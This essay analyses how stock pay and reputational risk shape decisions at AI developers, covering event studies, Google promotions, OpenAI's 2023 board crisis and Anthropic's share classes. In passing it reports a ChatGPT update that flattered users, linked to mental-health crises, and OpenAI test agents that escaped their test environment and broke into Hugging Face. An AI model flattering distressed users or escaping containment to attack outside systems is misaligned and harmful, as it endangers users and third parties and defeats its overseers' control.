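The decision that followed is easier to classify because OpenAI's leaders knew the fault in the model they chose. The company went back to its March version, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

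Some of the harm may have been serious. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths. Users and their families were harmed first and most, and the company later faced legal claims and lost trust. Neither OpenAI nor the Times mentions any employee who lost pay over the release.

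In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which flattered users less and responded better to those in distress. Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all staff that competition had never been so strong and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By then the leaders knew a good deal about the dangers of a chatbot that tries too hard to please. Staff who pursued that goal were doing what their leaders had asked, and stock pay would only have given them another reason to do it.

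The legal claims have since multiplied. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in addition to five complaints from private plaintiffs. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* covers another suit from the same month, which alleges that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a private case in which the complaint accuses OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. Nobody has yet proved these allegations. If a court accepted the last one, it would be finding that the company wanted to put engagement first, and the employees who carried out that policy would pass the approval test.

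### Promotion at Google

The evidence from Google concerns everyday work rather than a single bad launch, and much of it describes past practice. Michael Lynch, a software engineer who left in 2018, described the old promotion system in his essay *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself*. A committee of people who had never worked with him judged a written file of his achievements. He had spent much of his time repairing an old data system and adding tests to it. The committee turned him down, partly because it could not see the effect of his work.

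Lynch then began asking whether each task would help him get promoted, and he avoided those that would not. He had previously tried to write code that colleagues could maintain for five years, but now he only needed it to last until his promotion.

Lynch's case is a clearer agency problem than either Llama 4 or the GPT-4o update. He made the choice himself, the committee could not see it, and shareholders who had known would have wanted the code to last. He also stated his reason, whereas the public record on Meta and OpenAI shows the damage but not the employees' motives. But Lynch reports no harm to Google's reputation, and the account comes from one man, whom the company had refused to promote.

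Another former employee made the opposite complaint. Praveen Seshadri, who joined Google when it bought his company, wrote in *The maze is in the mouse* (2023) that staff were stuck in a maze of approvals and reviews and that avoiding risk had come to matter more than anything else. Both men may be right, because even a strict launch review is unlikely to catch code that will be hard to maintain in three years.

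In 2022 Google replaced the review system with Googler Reviews and Development, which has one full review a year instead of two and requires less paperwork. Employees can still be promoted twice a year. Fewer reviews may leave more time for useful work, but they do not change what counts as an achievement. Finding out whether Google now gives more credit for maintenance and testing would require recent promotion files.

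Orosz (2026) writes in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that Meta's engineers used to be free to balance business interests against solid engineering, and that the company's leaders began to dismantle this culture around April 2026. If he is right, any loss of quality follows from a leadership policy that the controlling shareholder supports or at least tolerates.

Job cuts can create an agency problem, because employees who expect to lose their jobs and unvested stock within months have less to fear from a scandal two years later. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, reports that Meta's plan would have eliminated thousands of jobs.

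### Warning signs

A director or outside assessor can use records that most companies already keep to look for shortcuts before a scandal breaks. No single sign proves that somebody took a shortcut, but each can show where the approval test is worth applying.

An assessor can start with promotion files, reading 50 successful ones from the past year and counting how many rest on a launch date or a benchmark score, and how many on finding a fault or delaying a release for good reason. If 40 fall into the first group and none into the second, employees will have noticed which work earns promotion. The count needs careful interpretation, because launching products is most people's job and many launches deserve credit. It is more telling if nobody has ever been promoted for work that slowed a launch.

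It also matters who runs the tests, because a team that tests its own launch can choose an easy version of them. The assessor should check that the published results came from the same model that customers received. This check would have exposed the Llama 4 problem before the announcement. OpenAI had separate testers, but it released the GPT-4o update despite their doubts. The company has since promised to block launches over faults in a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. The assessor can ask how many launches it has blocked or delayed for this reason.

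Some risks have no test. OpenAI, for example, had none for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4% of the AI papers it examined from five large companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, medical uses or false information, and attributed this at least partly to commercial incentives. But the figure for six universities was only 6%, so profit cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing the risks staff have raised in writing with the tests the company runs will show which concerns nobody has followed up.

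The assessor should examine waived reviews even when nothing has gone wrong. If one model in twenty has a serious fault, a team that waives reviews of ten models still has about a 60% chance that none of them has one. The assessor should find out who asked for each waiver, who granted it, what reason they gave, and whether the granter's bonus depended on the launch. Waivers that cluster in the last weeks before a deadline or a bonus decision are more suspicious than those spread over the year. If the requester described the risk honestly in writing and an executive with no stake in the launch date accepted it, the waiver probably passes the approval test.

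The last sign is that the people who made a decision tend to leave before its results are known. AI researchers change jobs often, so the assessor needs to compare departures with normal turnover. If 15% of staff leave each year, about 28% of any group will have gone after two years, so 5 departures among the 20 people behind a launch would be normal. Twelve would be worth a closer look, especially if similar teams had kept most of their people. The timing also matters, because someone who resigns soon after a successful launch and before the first complaint may have escaped the consequences, while a later resignation may be a response to the complaints.

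## Estimating what a lost reputation costs shareholders

The skipped-test calculation assumed that a scandal would cut the company's value by 5%. Economists have estimated the real losses in company value from several kinds of corporate misconduct, mostly by measuring how far share prices fell when the news came out. Their average estimates range from roughly zero to about a quarter of a company's value, depending largely on who the victims were.

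### How an event study works

An event study compares what a company's shares did after a piece of news with what they would probably have done without it. To learn how the shares usually behave, researchers look at daily prices from before the event. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used 260 days of prices, ending two days before the news, to estimate α and β in the equation

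*expected return = α + β × market return*

A return is the percentage change in price over a day. β measures how strongly the shares respond to the whole market, and α is how much they tend to rise or fall when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers usually add up abnormal returns over a few days around the news, because some traders hear of it early and others react late.

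For example, suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1.5. If the market falls by 1% on the day of the news, the company's shares should fall by 1.5%. If they actually fall by 4%, the abnormal return is −2.5%, a loss of $2.5 billion. If the company has to pay $500 million in fines and compensation, researchers subtract that and count the remaining $2 billion as reputational loss.

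Nobody observes reputation directly, so the remainder also includes any other cost the researchers did not subtract. For example, a company forced to stop a profitable but forbidden practice loses future profits even if everybody trusts it as much as before. To check for this, Armour and his co-authors compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as selling people unsuitable products, with misconduct that did not, such as disclosing information to the market late. They found no significant difference in the losses.

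A single case rarely gives a reliable estimate. If a company's shares ordinarily move by about 2.5% a day, their return over three days varies by about 4.3%, and a reputational loss of 2% would be hard to tell from chance. Averaging over 25 unrelated cases reduces that variation to a fifth, or about 0.9%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from collections of similar cases.

### False accounts

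The largest estimates concern companies that lied to their investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 enforcement actions that American federal authorities began over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. The 384 companies with the necessary data lost 38% of their market value on average.

These cases need an extra subtraction because false accounts inflate the share price until someone discovers them. Suppose investors value a company at 1.5 times its assets, which are really worth $100 million. Its managers report $110 million, so its market value rises from $150 million to $165 million. When the truth comes out, the company loses $15 million of value even if nobody trusts it any less. Karpoff and his co-authors called this loss the readjustment effect and estimated it from the assets each company later wrote off.

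The 384 companies lost $152.5 billion in total. The readjustment accounts for $37.4 billion of this, and fines and investors' lawsuits for $13.6 billion. The remaining $101.5 billion, about 7.5 times the legal penalties, is the estimated reputational loss. It includes worse terms from customers, suppliers and lenders, and the cost of new controls and of managers' time spent on the investigation.

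American cases unfold slowly, which makes the loss harder to estimate. The average enforcement period lasted over 50 months, and a company might announce an irregularity, then an investigation, then charges and finally a settlement. Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal returns on all these dates. This method misses news that leaked between them, and about half of the companies failed or left the stock market along the way, so the total may understate the loss.

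An AI developer that lied about its revenue might well suffer a loss on this scale. The comparison is weaker for a developer that released a faulty model, because investors could still believe its accounts. Still, one finding suggests that AI developers have a lot to lose. Reputational losses were larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that customers or suppliers trust but cannot enforce in court. An AI developer's customers rely on many such promises, for instance that next month's version of a model will be as careful with their work as this month's.

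### British penalties and the question of who was harmed

Britain offered a cleaner test for about ten years, until 2011. Its financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange usually said nothing publicly about an investigation until it was finished, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Investors hardly ever sued afterwards, so almost all the news reached the market on one day.

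Armour and colleagues started from 341 announcements and kept the 40 that concerned a listed company, had not leaked and stated the full cost. The companies lost an average of 1.68% of their value over three days. Fines account for 0.15 percentage points of this loss and compensation for 0.12. The remaining 1.41 points are about nine times the fines, or about five times the fines and compensation together.

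The average hides a sharp division between second-party and third-party harm.

| Percentage of company value | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to third parties (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share price | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Change left after subtracting payments | −2.31 | +0.43 |

Companies in the left-hand column had, for example, sold customers unsuitable mortgage products. Many of those on the right had neglected anti-money-laundering checks or failed to report trades. Regulators fined the companies on the right more heavily, relative to their size, yet their share prices did not fall. The small rise in their share prices is probably due to chance, although the study also suggests that some investors may have been relieved that the news was not worse.

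Fourteen cases are too few to prove that harm to outsiders costs shareholders nothing. Judging by the published test statistics, the data are compatible with a true reputational loss of nearly 2%. However, the difference between the two groups is statistically significant, and it also appeared when the researchers put back many of the cases they had excluded.

Pollution is a larger test, because most of its victims live near a factory and may never buy anything from its owner. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly examined 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000. According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation. Fines and clean-up costs were more than enough to explain shareholders' losses. In the cases with data on penalties, legal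 costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while the shares lost only 0.62%. Investors may have expected smaller penalties when they first heard the news, or thought the company might escape them.

When the three left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, they attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but could not statistically distinguish that share from zero. Share prices fell more when the eventual fine was larger, regardless of the type of harm. Their data end before social media and before many funds began to screen companies for environmental damage, so polluters may lose more from reputational damage today.

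A customer who learns that a company cheated other customers expects to be cheated too, and asks for a lower price or leaves. A customer who learns that the company harmed strangers may disapprove but still gets the same product at the same price. Share prices therefore fall after second-party harm but may barely move after third-party harm unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for it. Without that penalty, employees who own stock have little financial reason to prevent third-party harm.

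In the example of the skipped test, the victims are third parties, so the evidence suggests that the shares would fall mainly if customers began to fear for their own data. They quite likely would, because a company that uses an AI model may see any serious failure of the model as a warning. A bank's depositors, by contrast, have no reason to think that lax checks on money laundering will hurt them. Whether the victims are customers or third parties could therefore matter less in AI than it did in British finance, but nobody has tested this on AI developers.

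### Evidence from AI and cyber incidents

The most famous case is Google's February 2023 demonstration of its chatbot Bard, which made a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% in a day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion, while the American market fell by only about 1%. But Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and investors may have worried more about Google falling behind Microsoft than about one wrong answer. Although the shares recovered within a few months, this does not prove that the first reaction was mistaken, because other news had moved the price by then.

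Larger samples mostly cover companies that use AI. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. The losses were greater for smaller companies and for recent failures. Inaccurate results did the most damage, followed by safety failures, breaches of privacy and unfair treatment. That order fits the division between second and third parties reasonably well, since wrong answers annoy paying customers, while an unfair hiring tool harms applicants who never chose it. This is only a plausible reading, because the study did not sort its cases by victim.

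*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, but this estimate is too unreliable to use in a calculation about pay. It covers only five companies, and four losses of 5% and one of 85% would also average 21%. The five companies also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than companies without incidents. Companies already in trouble may have more incidents, or lose more when one happens.

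Investors may also mark shares down before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American companies around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using earlier environmental, social and governance ratings as a sign of how well each company managed its risks. In the two weeks after the release, shares of low-rated companies did about 4 percentage points worse than those of high-rated ones, after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Ratings for privacy and data security mattered most.

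Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between the two groups, but the price of insurance against a very large fall in the share price rose more for the companies with poor social ratings. Ceccarelli and Wang concluded that investors wanted a higher return for holding shares exposed to AI accidents. If so, an event study understates the full cost of carelessness, because it captures only the part that surprises investors when the accident happens. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies to study the use of AI rather than its development, so their percentages do not apply directly to OpenAI or Google.

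Research on cyberattacks suggests caution about all these averages. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found an average abnormal loss of 0.89%, which was highly significant by the usual tests. However, those tests assume that the cases are independent and that share prices are no more volatile than usual around the event. Companies that suffer cyberattacks are often similar, so their shares tend to move together and each case adds less evidence than the tests assume. News of an attack also makes share prices more volatile. Once the paper corrected for both problems, the average effect was no longer significant.

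Data breaches, however, cost companies 1.3% on average, or $1.9 billion, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, showed no clear effect. The contrast makes sense if customers care more about their own records than about the company's lost working days.

As a working figure, a director could assume that a serious incident that harms customers causes a reputational loss of 1% to 3% of the company's market value. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $10 billion to $30 billion. The true figure may be lower, because larger companies in the British study lost a smaller share of their value, and the largest was worth only £108 billion. For harm to outsiders, it is safest to start with the likely legal bill, then check whether adding a 2% reputational loss would change the decision. A scandal that threatens the company's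 survival, or shows that it lied to investors, needs a much higher estimate.

### Companies without a daily share price

This loss is much harder to estimate for a private company such as OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, but outsiders have only a handful of share prices from the months before and after with which to estimate the effect.

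| Date (2026) | Value of OpenAI | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Funding round |
| Early July | $908 billion | Trades in existing shares |
| August | $852 billion | Purchase of employees' shares by OpenAI |
| November | $1.25 trillion | First part of a new funding round |

The March figure comes from a Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*, and the July figure from Dina (2026), *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*. The August purchase, which cost OpenAI nearly $7 billion, is reported in Russian by Darth Sahara (2026), *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд*.

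Changes in OpenAI's valuation are weak evidence of what the break-in cost shareholders. The valuation fell 6% from July to August, but OpenAI was itself the buyer in August, and the price matched the one from March, so it may not have reflected any news since then. By November the valuation was 47% higher than in March, but the business had also had eight more months to grow.

Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion for its November round, $250 billion more than it got. The break-in may not explain that shortfall, because investors had also lowered their expectations for Anthropic's valuation, from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. An event study would use the market's movement to remove a general decline like this one, but four prices in eight months are too few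 to do that reliably.

Directors of a private company can look at its own records instead. They can compare contract renewals, the discounts needed to win sales, and the number of job candidates who turned the company down before and after an incident. Maréchal and colleagues cite earlier research in which banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales after data breaches, so the damage can show up in such figures. Customers who never heard of the incident, or whom it could not affect, make a useful comparison group.

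A stock-market listing helps only gradually. Anthropic, for example, will not have 260 days of prices until late 2027. Until then, researchers can subtract the market's return from Anthropic's, as Karpoff and colleagues did, but this ignores how strongly its shares usually respond to the market. SpaceX, which develops AI alongside its rockets and satellites, listed in June, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Its share price will be less informative about any one AI model, for the same reason that Alphabet's is.

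### California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), but asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $100 million is 0.008% of OpenAI, so shareholders would barely notice the loss if Hugging Face's demands were the whole cost.

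State governments may make the break-in far more expensive. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), describes the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents and as the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which in law means endangering the public at large, and of misleading people about its safeguards.

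Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims, and the eventual cost could range from legal fees to a large share of some product's profits.

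An event study would count any money OpenAI surrendered under such an order as a legal penalty, and only further losses as reputational, but shareholders would bear both. As with pollution, they would be paying for harm to people who were not the company's customers, and the amount would depend on the attorney general's decision to sue as well as on the damage. An employee trying to predict that amount in July would have had to guess whether the agents would escape, whether a state would act and what a court would order.

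These costs can take years to arrive. In October 2023 a large group of American states sued Meta over features that they said had harmed children's mental health. Meta had introduced many of the features long before the suit, and it settled for $17 billion nearly three years later, in August 2026. OpenAI's case has moved faster so far, but employees who sold shares back to the company in August 2026 were paid three months before California sued.

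## Deciding whose long-term interest pay should serve

In the calculations so far, the purpose of pay has been to prevent losses to shareholders, but a board can choose a different purpose. It has to decide what it wants employees to protect before it settles any terms of stock pay, and the answer is not obvious at a company that says it builds AI for the benefit of humanity.

### Shareholders, a public purpose or everyone affected

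The simplest goal is long-run share value, meaning what the company is worth to an owner who never plans to sell. Its main advantage is that people can check it. Investors price a listed company every day, managers cannot easily distort that price for long, and executives who miss a financial target cannot point to another goal as an excuse. The goal also gives a company that looks far enough ahead a financial reason to treat customers well, because customers who lose trust stop paying.

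But even over a long horizon, harm to outsiders may barely move the share price unless a court or regulator makes the company pay, and shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a step with a 1% chance of doing $20 trillion of damage to the world and bankrupting the company. The expected damage is $200 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is only $10 billion. They gain from any such step that adds more than $10 billion to the company's value, however long they intend to hold their shares.

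Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should pursue profit alone, and that shareholders who care about other things can spend their own money on them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that this argument fails when nobody can cheaply undo the harm a company causes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, illustrates their point with coal, since not burning it cuts pollution more efficiently than cleaning the air later. Similarly, no donation by shareholders can make personal details private again once a model has revealed them. Hart and Zingales concluded that companies should serve everything their shareholders care about, which may include clean air as well as money.

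A board could instead choose a stated public purpose. It can then name a harm that it wants to avoid even at shareholders' expense, and recruit people who also want to avoid it. Some evidence from companies owned by charitable foundations, which are common in several European countries, is encouraging. *Amoral Drift* cites research that these companies have been relatively profitable, and that scholars think foundation ownership helps a company resist short-term pressure or stick to its mission. The weakness of a public purpose is that it is vague. Anthropic, for example, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Different teams could cite this either to release a model before a less careful competitor does or to hold the same model back.

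The broadest goal for pay is to serve everyone the company affects. The strangers in the skipped-test example have no contract with the company and no vote, and they may not learn for years what happened to them. The company's staff are often the first to know about such risks. However, these people's interests conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Directors who must consider customers, employees, neighbours and shareholders can defend almost any decision as good for one of these groups.

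Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance all three goals, as Anthropic explains in its registration statement. Courts rarely question how directors strike that balance if they took care and had no conflict of interest. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth can sue over it. Many Anthropic employees could meet that threshold once they own their shares outright, but the people whose details a model revealed would have no such claim.

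Ordinary stock pay rewards employees for only one side of the balance between profit and public benefit. An engineer's shares gain value when investors expect more profit, whether or not the company benefits the public.

### The superstakeholder argument

Hart and Zingales call a listed company's gradual loss of its social commitments "amoral drift". In their model, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and run it in a dirtier, more profitable way. A small shareholder may prefer the clean company, but she knows her shares will not decide the outcome, so she does not feel responsible and accepts the higher price. Directors who want to keep control foresee this and abandon the commitments themselves. Founders can resist the drift by giving most of the votes to themselves or to a body with a social mission.

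OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened ordinary shareholders in this way. *Amoral Drift* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both companies gave large stakes in future profit to their employees and to the technology companies that supply their computing power. These groups, which the chapter calls superstakeholders, have the same interest in profit as shareholders, and they can also bring the company to a halt by withdrawing their labour or servers. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

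The argument depends on how the company pays its staff. An employee on a fixed salary gains little if a risky product succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, so she has reason to prefer a stable company. If she is paid in stock, she gains much more from a success. AI researchers also have less to fear from failure than most employees, because competitors are keen to hire them.

This explains what superstakeholders want, but it does not prove they caused OpenAI's move towards profit. Developing advanced AI required far more money than donors were willing to give, so OpenAI would have needed investors even if it had paid all its staff in cash. Altman, who led much of its commercial expansion, owned no equity in the company.

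### OpenAI in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's non-profit fired Altman on 17 November 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all the employees. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

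Employees had a lot of money at stake because they were waiting to sell some of their equity to the investment firm Thrive Capital and others. After the firing, outside investors began to pull out of such purchases and considered valuing their own stakes at zero. Thrive's purchase eventually closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly triple the $29 billion of a year earlier. *Amoral Drift* describes this as an increase of nearly 300%, but it is an increase of 176%. Ignoring any dilution, an employee whose equity had been worth $1 million at the earlier price would have had about $2.8 million if the sale went ahead, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed.

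In their letter, the employees gave other reasons, writing that the directors had shown themselves incompetent to oversee OpenAI and had never supplied written evidence for their accusations. The employees also reported that the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. An employee with no equity could have made the same objections. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said staff believed that the company would collapse unless Altman returned. She said some were about to make a lot of money from the sale, while others cared about their colleagues and their work, or were afraid to oppose Altman.

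The number of signatures helps a little in weighing these explanations. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff within a year, so about 385 of its 770 employees were recent arrivals with little or nothing to sell yet. Even if all the longer-serving employees were among the 700 who signed, at least 315 newcomers must have signed too. The pending sale cannot have been the newcomers' main reason, although they did stand to lose their unvested equity. They may also have found it hard to refuse when nine in ten colleagues had agreed. The order in which people signed would be better evidence. If money was the main motive, people with a lot to sell should have signed earlier than colleagues of similar seniority with less.

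Microsoft's part in the episode makes it even harder to isolate the effect of stock. Its job offer made the employees' threat to leave believable and less risky for them, and the directors knew that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's servers. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that it can "only speculate" about what happened. Employees were so hard to replace that they would have had much of their power even without equity, but equity gave them another reason to use that power to protect the company's value.

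### Why weak individual incentives can produce strong group pressure

The engineer in the running example expects to lose only $1,000 of her $4 million in stock by skipping the test. The same stock can matter far more in a dispute between the staff and the board, because the dispute can change the company's value much more and taking part requires much less of her than running the test.

Suppose the board of her $1 trillion company holds back a new model for a year to serve the company's public purpose, and this lowers the company's value by 10%. The engineer loses $400,000. If employees together own 16% of the company, they lose $16 billion. They can also threaten to leave, and a developer that lost most of its researchers at once might lose most of its value, far more than it would lose from the delay.

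Her signature on a protest letter is still one of 5,000. If it raises the chance of changing the board's mind by one in 5,000, it is worth only $80 to her. But signing takes a minute, and she has to leave only if the threat fails, while running the test costs her $200,000 in expected promotion. Her stock is therefore too small to make her run the test but may be large enough to make her sign a letter. Colleagues can also see who has signed but not that she skipped a test, so refusing to sign may be worse for her than signing.

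Employees can use the same collective power to demand more caution, such as a rule that everyone must run tests like this one, because they lose money as a group when tests are skipped. A director should expect staff with a lot of stock to welcome controls that protect the share price and to resist sacrifices that mainly benefit outsiders.

### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Staff can easily act together when they face a public decision with a clear deadline. Most decisions at an AI developer are smaller and less visible, and in these a company can behave irresponsibly without anyone planning it, even if everyone who works there is conscientious. The people most worried about AI may never apply, and the employees who understand a risk may have little contact with those who could stop the launch. An engineer who refuses a task knows that a colleague will probably do it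 instead, so her refusal may harm her career without preventing anything. Employees may each think that a launch is premature but assume that all their colleagues are happy with it.

Many employees would defend risky work by arguing that if their company slowed down and went bankrupt, less careful developers would take its place, and it would lose its chance to influence regulation or set an example. This may be true of some companies, but employees of several competing developers each believe that their own employer is the most careful, and most of them must be wrong. The belief is convenient for employees who own stock, because it lets them get rich while doing what they think is right.

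Pay may also have little to do with how a company behaves. A company that doubles its staff every year will struggle to keep a common culture. Many people treat their work as a job, and think more about their families and whether they like their colleagues than about where the industry is heading. In that case, changing employees' stock compensation would make little difference.

A board can find out more by asking staff anonymously, before a major launch, whether they would delay it and why. If most would, but nobody has objected openly, the problem is that employees either don't know their colleagues agree with them or are afraid to speak up. If most would go ahead, the board can ask whether they would still do so if their stock were worth nothing. People may not know, so their answers are only a rough guide.

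### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's charter separates control of the company from financial stakes in it more thoroughly than most charters do. Anthropic describes its five classes of stock at the start of its registration statement.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, employees and founders | 49.9% of general shareholder votes | Yes |
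| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the Trust elects the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees appoint their own successors. The founders must vote their single Class F share jointly. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

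Class E is the most unusual part because it gives employees votes that do not come from their ordinary stock. The opening pages of the registration statement do not list the "limited matters" on which employees vote, and refer readers to a later section on the company's capital stock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls these matters "specified protections". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This suggests that employees vote on at least some questions about the Trust's powers, but anyone relying on those votes would need to check the exact list in the charter.

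Class E makes the Trust safer if the founders could otherwise overrule it alone, because they would now need employees' consent, but it weakens the Trust if nobody could otherwise overrule it, because the employees' votes create a way to do so. Class E shares have no claim on profits, but in a dispute over 10% of the company's value, an employee with the average $44 million in options and RSUs would have $4.4 million at stake. The charter may therefore have given a formal vote to the people whom *Amoral Drift* regards as the main threat to the mission. Employees also know the models best, however, and many may have joined because of the mission.

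It is less clear how outside shareholders could overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's legal advisers described a safeguard for stockholders that required a large majority of them, with the required majority rising over time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the charter that applied shortly before the listing, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

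Critics doubt that the Trust will put safety ahead of profit. *Amoral Drift* points out that, under the 2023 arrangements, the company and large stockholders could sue the trustees. They might well do so over a decision that cost the company money, but would be unlikely to object to one that was profitable and unsafe. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He also criticises Anthropic for playing down in its filing both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. A commenter on the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suspected that even the board had less real power than the employees and leadership. OpenAI's directors discovered roughly the same thing at their own company.

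Anthropic's case rests on the independence of the trustees. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it keeps them free of any financial interest so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. They are not meant to manage the company or set its strategy. The founders are meant to keep control with people whom the company considers "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to its filing, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that any slowdown in AI development would have to involve the whole industry, because one company slowing down alone would achieve little. The advisers who helped design the Trust called it a "modest experiment". Its hardest test would be a decision that cost founders and employees a large part of their wealth.

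The arrangement may also cost investors money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some of them to value the stock less highly. Employees would bear part of that cost through their own shares. But limiting ordinary shareholders' votes does not always depress returns. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The voting structure may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on extra votes.

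### Loosening the tie to money

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do this without losing control, because their majority of the general vote comes from the Class F share, which has no financial value. Each founder would then have much less to gain personally from a higher share price.

A founder who has pledged her shares to charity still has an interest in a high share price, because until the shares are sold, a higher price means more money for the causes she cares about. She may take risks for the charity's sake that she would not take to enrich herself. Giving the shares early to charities that sell them at once would reduce her interest in the price much more than a promise to give later. It would also leave her with less to lose from a scandal, so the company would have to rely more on her sense of duty to protect its reputation.

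The same problem affects Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg reports that the company put 846.8 million Class N shares into it, about 5% of the company. At the offer price, they are worth about $70 billion. The fund has no ordinary vote, but how much good it can do depends partly on Anthropic's profits.

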